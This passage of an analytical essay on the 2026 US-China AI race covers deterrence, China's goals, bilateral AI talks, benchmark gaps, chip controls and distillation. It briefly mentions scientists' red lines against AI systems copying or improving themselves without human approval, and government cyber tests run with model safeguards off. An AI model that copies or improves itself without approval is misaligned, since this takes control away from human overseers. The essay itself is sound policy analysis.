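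There are several reasons to doubt that this would deter anyone. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an intelligence explosion could begin inside a company without any visible sign. OpenAI, for example, revealed its strongest mathematical model only when it had a result to announce. AI is also harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so each side may misjudge how close the other is. Cyberattacks might not stop a program, and a country that lost a data center could build another or spread the work among many.

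Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine a country bombing a nuclear power's data centers while officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think a country might take that risk again if it could see a rival's intelligence explosion under way. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

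People who favor racing can answer that weak threats of sabotage are a reason to protect data centers and keep racing. But if the threats are credible, the leading country cannot count on using its lead in peace. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence first and then accept its terms. A threat could therefore fail to stop the race and still help cause a war.

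### Whether China is in this race

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (Chan, 2026). Citing the 2017 national plan and the newer "AI Plus" program, he said they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and government. He said the military and security agencies also want AI for their own purposes. He did describe China's drive to make chips without foreign help as "Manhattan Project-like."

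The spending figures fit this account. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chan attributes China's approach partly to its shortage of chips and capital. The Chinese government may want to race but lack the means, and its behavior could change once it had more chips.

Alexander calls the Chinese strategy "fast follow." According to his account, which is based mostly on private conversations, China accepts having models one or two years behind the American ones and tries to win by putting AI into robots, drones and factories sooner. This would be a strange plan for a government that expected an intelligence explosion, which might make the leading country's advantage permanent.

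Some Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba. Alexander says that the Chinese do not really believe in superintelligence, but he makes an exception for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a step toward superintelligence. Companies also lead the pursuit of AGI in the United States, so the lack of a Chinese government project does not prove that China is out of the race. If DeepSeek succeeded, Beijing would be unlikely to leave the technology in private hands.

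Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that China's public behavior may not reveal its plans. They argue that American talk of a race could push Beijing into one, a danger that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described in 2018. Supporters of racing can reply that the United States cannot rely on China's present aims, because they could change faster than chip factories can be built.

### What Beijing says it wants

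China officially favors international rules for AI and opposes American limits on its access to the technology. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation in July 2025. Xi said at the White House in September 2026 that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). A country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the leader, so these statements are weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

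Chinese scientists have gone into more detail in unofficial meetings. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in signing a statement on "red lines" for AI. They agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that none should help design weapons of mass destruction. These scientists do not speak for Beijing, but their statement shows that some Chinese scientists also worry about losing control of AI, and it gives negotiators a starting point.

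### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

Official talks on AI resumed in 2026 after Trump and Xi agreed to them at a summit in Beijing in May. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued even talks about safety would help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean the talks concern only superintelligence. The announcement by China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), used "AI." Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"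 dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had explained what sort of incident would call for a warning.

The agreement sets no binding limits on either country, and neither has committed to slowing down. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

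The two governments have held at least one round of the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported China's commerce ministry as saying that it took place during trade talks shortly before the September summit. The next round, due in November, was still pending on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. It is unclear whether the promised round took place separately.

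Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both argue that the United States should enter such talks from a position of strength. The 2026 talks are a poor test of this because Washington asked for little. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is," and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules while Xi called for coordination on safety. A larger American lead might have won better terms, but only if the president had wanted limits. The talks do show that China will discuss AI safety when it is months behind, before it has clearly lost.

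### What Americans prefer

Most Americans prefer caution to speed in polls that make them choose. One poll, for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, offered voters a choice between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Time magazine reported in July 2024 that three-quarters of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so it could also appeal to people worried about China.

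Gallup asked 3,128 adults a more neutral question between 25 April and 5 May 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. But the question did not mention China, and both polls came before Kimi K3 and the alarms of September 2026.

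## How far ahead the United States is, and whether the lead will last

In 2026, estimates of the American lead over China ranged from under two months to about eight, and some analysts gave a percentage instead. The figures differ mainly because the analysts used different tests, and AI companies can prepare for some of them.

### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who have taken different exams. The method estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, so success on a hard test counts for more. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

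For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2 in figures that Epoch AI published in August. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six months earlier, scored 153.4. But the margin of error for Qwen runs from 150.8 to 160.4, so any single comparison of this kind is rough.

The US government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a similar method but runs its own tests. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. The private result is more informative because companies can train their models for public tests, sometimes without meaning to. CAISI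 belongs to one of the two competing governments, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

Stanford University's AI Index reported a much smaller gap, 2.7% in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, explains that this figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 led Dola-Seed 2.0, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, by 39 points, which means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage gap means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing anything about the models. Voters also tend to ask everyday questions, which many models now answer well.

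Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the estimate fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

### One model, several gaps

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test matters. The model was released on 16 July 2026, and analysts had not expected so strong a Chinese model until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that it came second in the company's private test of office work. Moonshot conceded in its *Kimi K3* announcement that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

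*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), uses these results to estimate the American lead in months. On the Artificial Analysis index, American models had reached K3's level only 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier. More than half of that index consists of short coding problems and tasks that a model carries out as an agent. On Epoch's index, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months, based on a K3 score that the analyst estimated from early results. In hard mathematics, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

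K3 did worst at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British and American government institutes ran together. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser. The best models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary user could get them to do.

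| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Office work, Artificial Analysis rating | 1,543 | 1,574 |
| Epoch index, analyst's estimates | 155.5 | about 161 |
| Browser flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |

### Looking back and looking forward

The figures in months given so far measure the *backward-looking gap*, which is how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will need to reach the ability that the leader has now. The two are equal if the follower always stays, say, six months behind on the same path. If the leader has just made a large jump, the forward-looking gap is longer.

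Anthropic made such a jump in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organizations. scaling01 estimates the model's Epoch score at 161, about 5.5 points above K3's. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year, a pace that would close the gap about five months after K3's release. In a fuller calculation, scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview on 23 December and Z.ai to do so on 31 December, about 8.6 and 8.8 months after its release, with a plausible range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. By this estimate, China was four to five months behind when measured against past American models, but would take eight or nine months from Mythos Preview's release to match it, the best American model.

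Neither measure includes models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but the analyst thinks American companies test theirs for longer before release, which could add another month to the real gap.

### After the autumn releases

Before the latest American releases, many people thought the gap was closing. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put it at two to three months, China Daily reported in October. Western experts generally put it at about six months (Volz and Metz, 2026, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*). On 23 October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which took fourth place on the Artificial Analysis index. It scored 55, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (Schock, 2026, *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf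 die Pelle*). The index had changed since July, and K3 scored 57 on the old version but 44 on the new one, so scores from the two versions can't be compared.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI then released stronger models. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The same article says that K3.1 Pro had taken only 93 days to match an earlier American model on a different index. Both can be true, because a follower can match an older model quickly while the leaders move further ahead.

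A test called GDPx also shows a large American lead. The research firm SemiAnalysis built it from 206 very difficult tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and AI research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 26 November 2026) reported scores of 19.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%, so the Chinese models tested scored lower still. Safety filters blocked some of the American models' attempts, so the scores may understate the lead. But much of the lead belongs to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google is also well behind them.

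China's public models were four to eight months behind on the more demanding tests for most of 2026. The gap probably widened in November, but it is too early to say confidently by how many months.

### Chips, money and power

China's biggest disadvantage is compute. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centers with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei site, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the American site's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same energy. The data center comparison covers only two sites. Nationally, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a White House report that puts the American share of the world's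 compute at 74%.

American AI also received $285.9 billion in private investment in 2025, about 23 times as much as Chinese AI, Rogelberg reports. China's advantages are a power grid with large spare capacity and a growing supply of researchers trained at home. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

Chinese companies have made up for some of their chip shortage by renting Nvidia chips abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes this harder by requiring data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies to get licenses for advanced AI chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely.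 In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Huawei's chips are becoming a partial substitute. In December DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering users' questions is easier to move to new chips than training a frontier model, which needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. But the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). LongCat became one of the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for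 AI models, though this doesn't yet show that Chinese chips can produce the world's best model.

### How much of the catch-up is copying

American companies and officials say that Chinese labs have caught up partly by distilling American models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. The agencies said that distillation was "the core" of these companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

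The agencies spoke of billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Training a model from scratch takes far more. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of that.

A model can learn a lot from even a small amount of the right data once it has had its basic training. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to train smaller models to reason. One of those models beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges is 20 times as large, although nobody outside the companies knows how many of the exchanges were useful.

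Distillation would also explain why the results are uneven. Chinese models do best at common tasks, for which it is easy to get examples from American models. K3 was weakest at hacking, where American models refuse many requests and so leave less to copy. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and companies everywhere train hardest for the tests that customers look at.

The analyst scaling01 offered another explanation for the catch-up, suggesting that following is easier when someone else has shown what works. The analyst also found that the leading Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, but warned that looking only at the most successful Chinese labs exaggerates the trend. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group gives more credit to Chinese engineering. He told Osmonbekov that having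 fewer chips had led Chinese labs to find ways to cut the calculations in one computationally intensive part of a language model to about a tenth.

If Chinese labs have progressed mostly by copying American models, American companies could slow them by guarding access to those models, and Chinese labs would struggle to take the lead without someone to copy. Progress from better engineering would be harder to stop and could eventually put a Chinese lab ahead. Both appear to have helped, but the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

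### Do chip controls work?

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia loses sales to US export controls, says the controls backfire. He told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that "the export control was a failure." He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers the determination and government support to develop faster. He would prefer Chinese developers to depend on American technology.

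Anthropic replies in its *2028* paper that a lack of compute is the main obstacle to China's catching up, and that selling China better chips would remove it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. His statement is stronger evidence than Anthropic's view because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, though Liang also had reason to want the ban lifted.

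Both sides may be right, but over different periods. The controls leave Chinese labs short of chips today and give China a reason to build an industry that could make the controls useless later. If AGI is only a year or two away, the shortage matters more, because Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by then. If AGI takes 15 years, Huang's warning matters more. So the disagreement about chip sales may come from a disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

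A similar dispute concerns whether American companies should publish their models' weights. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024 that closing models would not keep them from China, because a stolen model fits on a thumb drive. He thought the United States would do better to stay ahead by building an open ecosystem and moving quickly. Meta has since become more cautious. Epoch AI lists Meta's newer model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's own service.

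Advocates of openness can point to the wide use of Chinese open models. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in the 30 days to early October. Such use can help a country set technical standards and win customers. But publishing a frontier model's weights would give Chinese labs immediate access to them, so openness suits a contest over diffusion better than a race to AGI.

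### What lab leaders and forecasters expect

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind. He doubted whether Chinese companies could go beyond the frontier, because they had yet to produce an advance as important as the transformer, the design Google researchers invented in 2017 that underlies today's language models. Liang had made a similar point in 2024, when he said that the real gap was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people spoke of.

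Other Chinese lab leaders have been cautious. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years, Bloomberg reported. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said there that the gap might be widening.

By June, Tang was more confident. According to *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026), he told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's best model before the end of the year. Musk expected it to take longer. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so even if a Chinese lab reaches the level Tang had in mind, it will not have caught up.

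Sentinel, a forecasting group, gives a 73% chance (plausible range 65% to 80%) that a Chinese model will score at least 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027. A score of 160 is roughly the level of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. If a Chinese model reaches that score by then, China will have taken up to nine months to match Fable 5, but that would be weak evidence about who will be ahead at that point.

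Prediction markets can be misread as forecasts of which country will develop AGI first. At least one question on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has "China or the US" in its title but resolves YES if either country announces AGI. Its price therefore reflects how likely an announcement is, not which country will make it.
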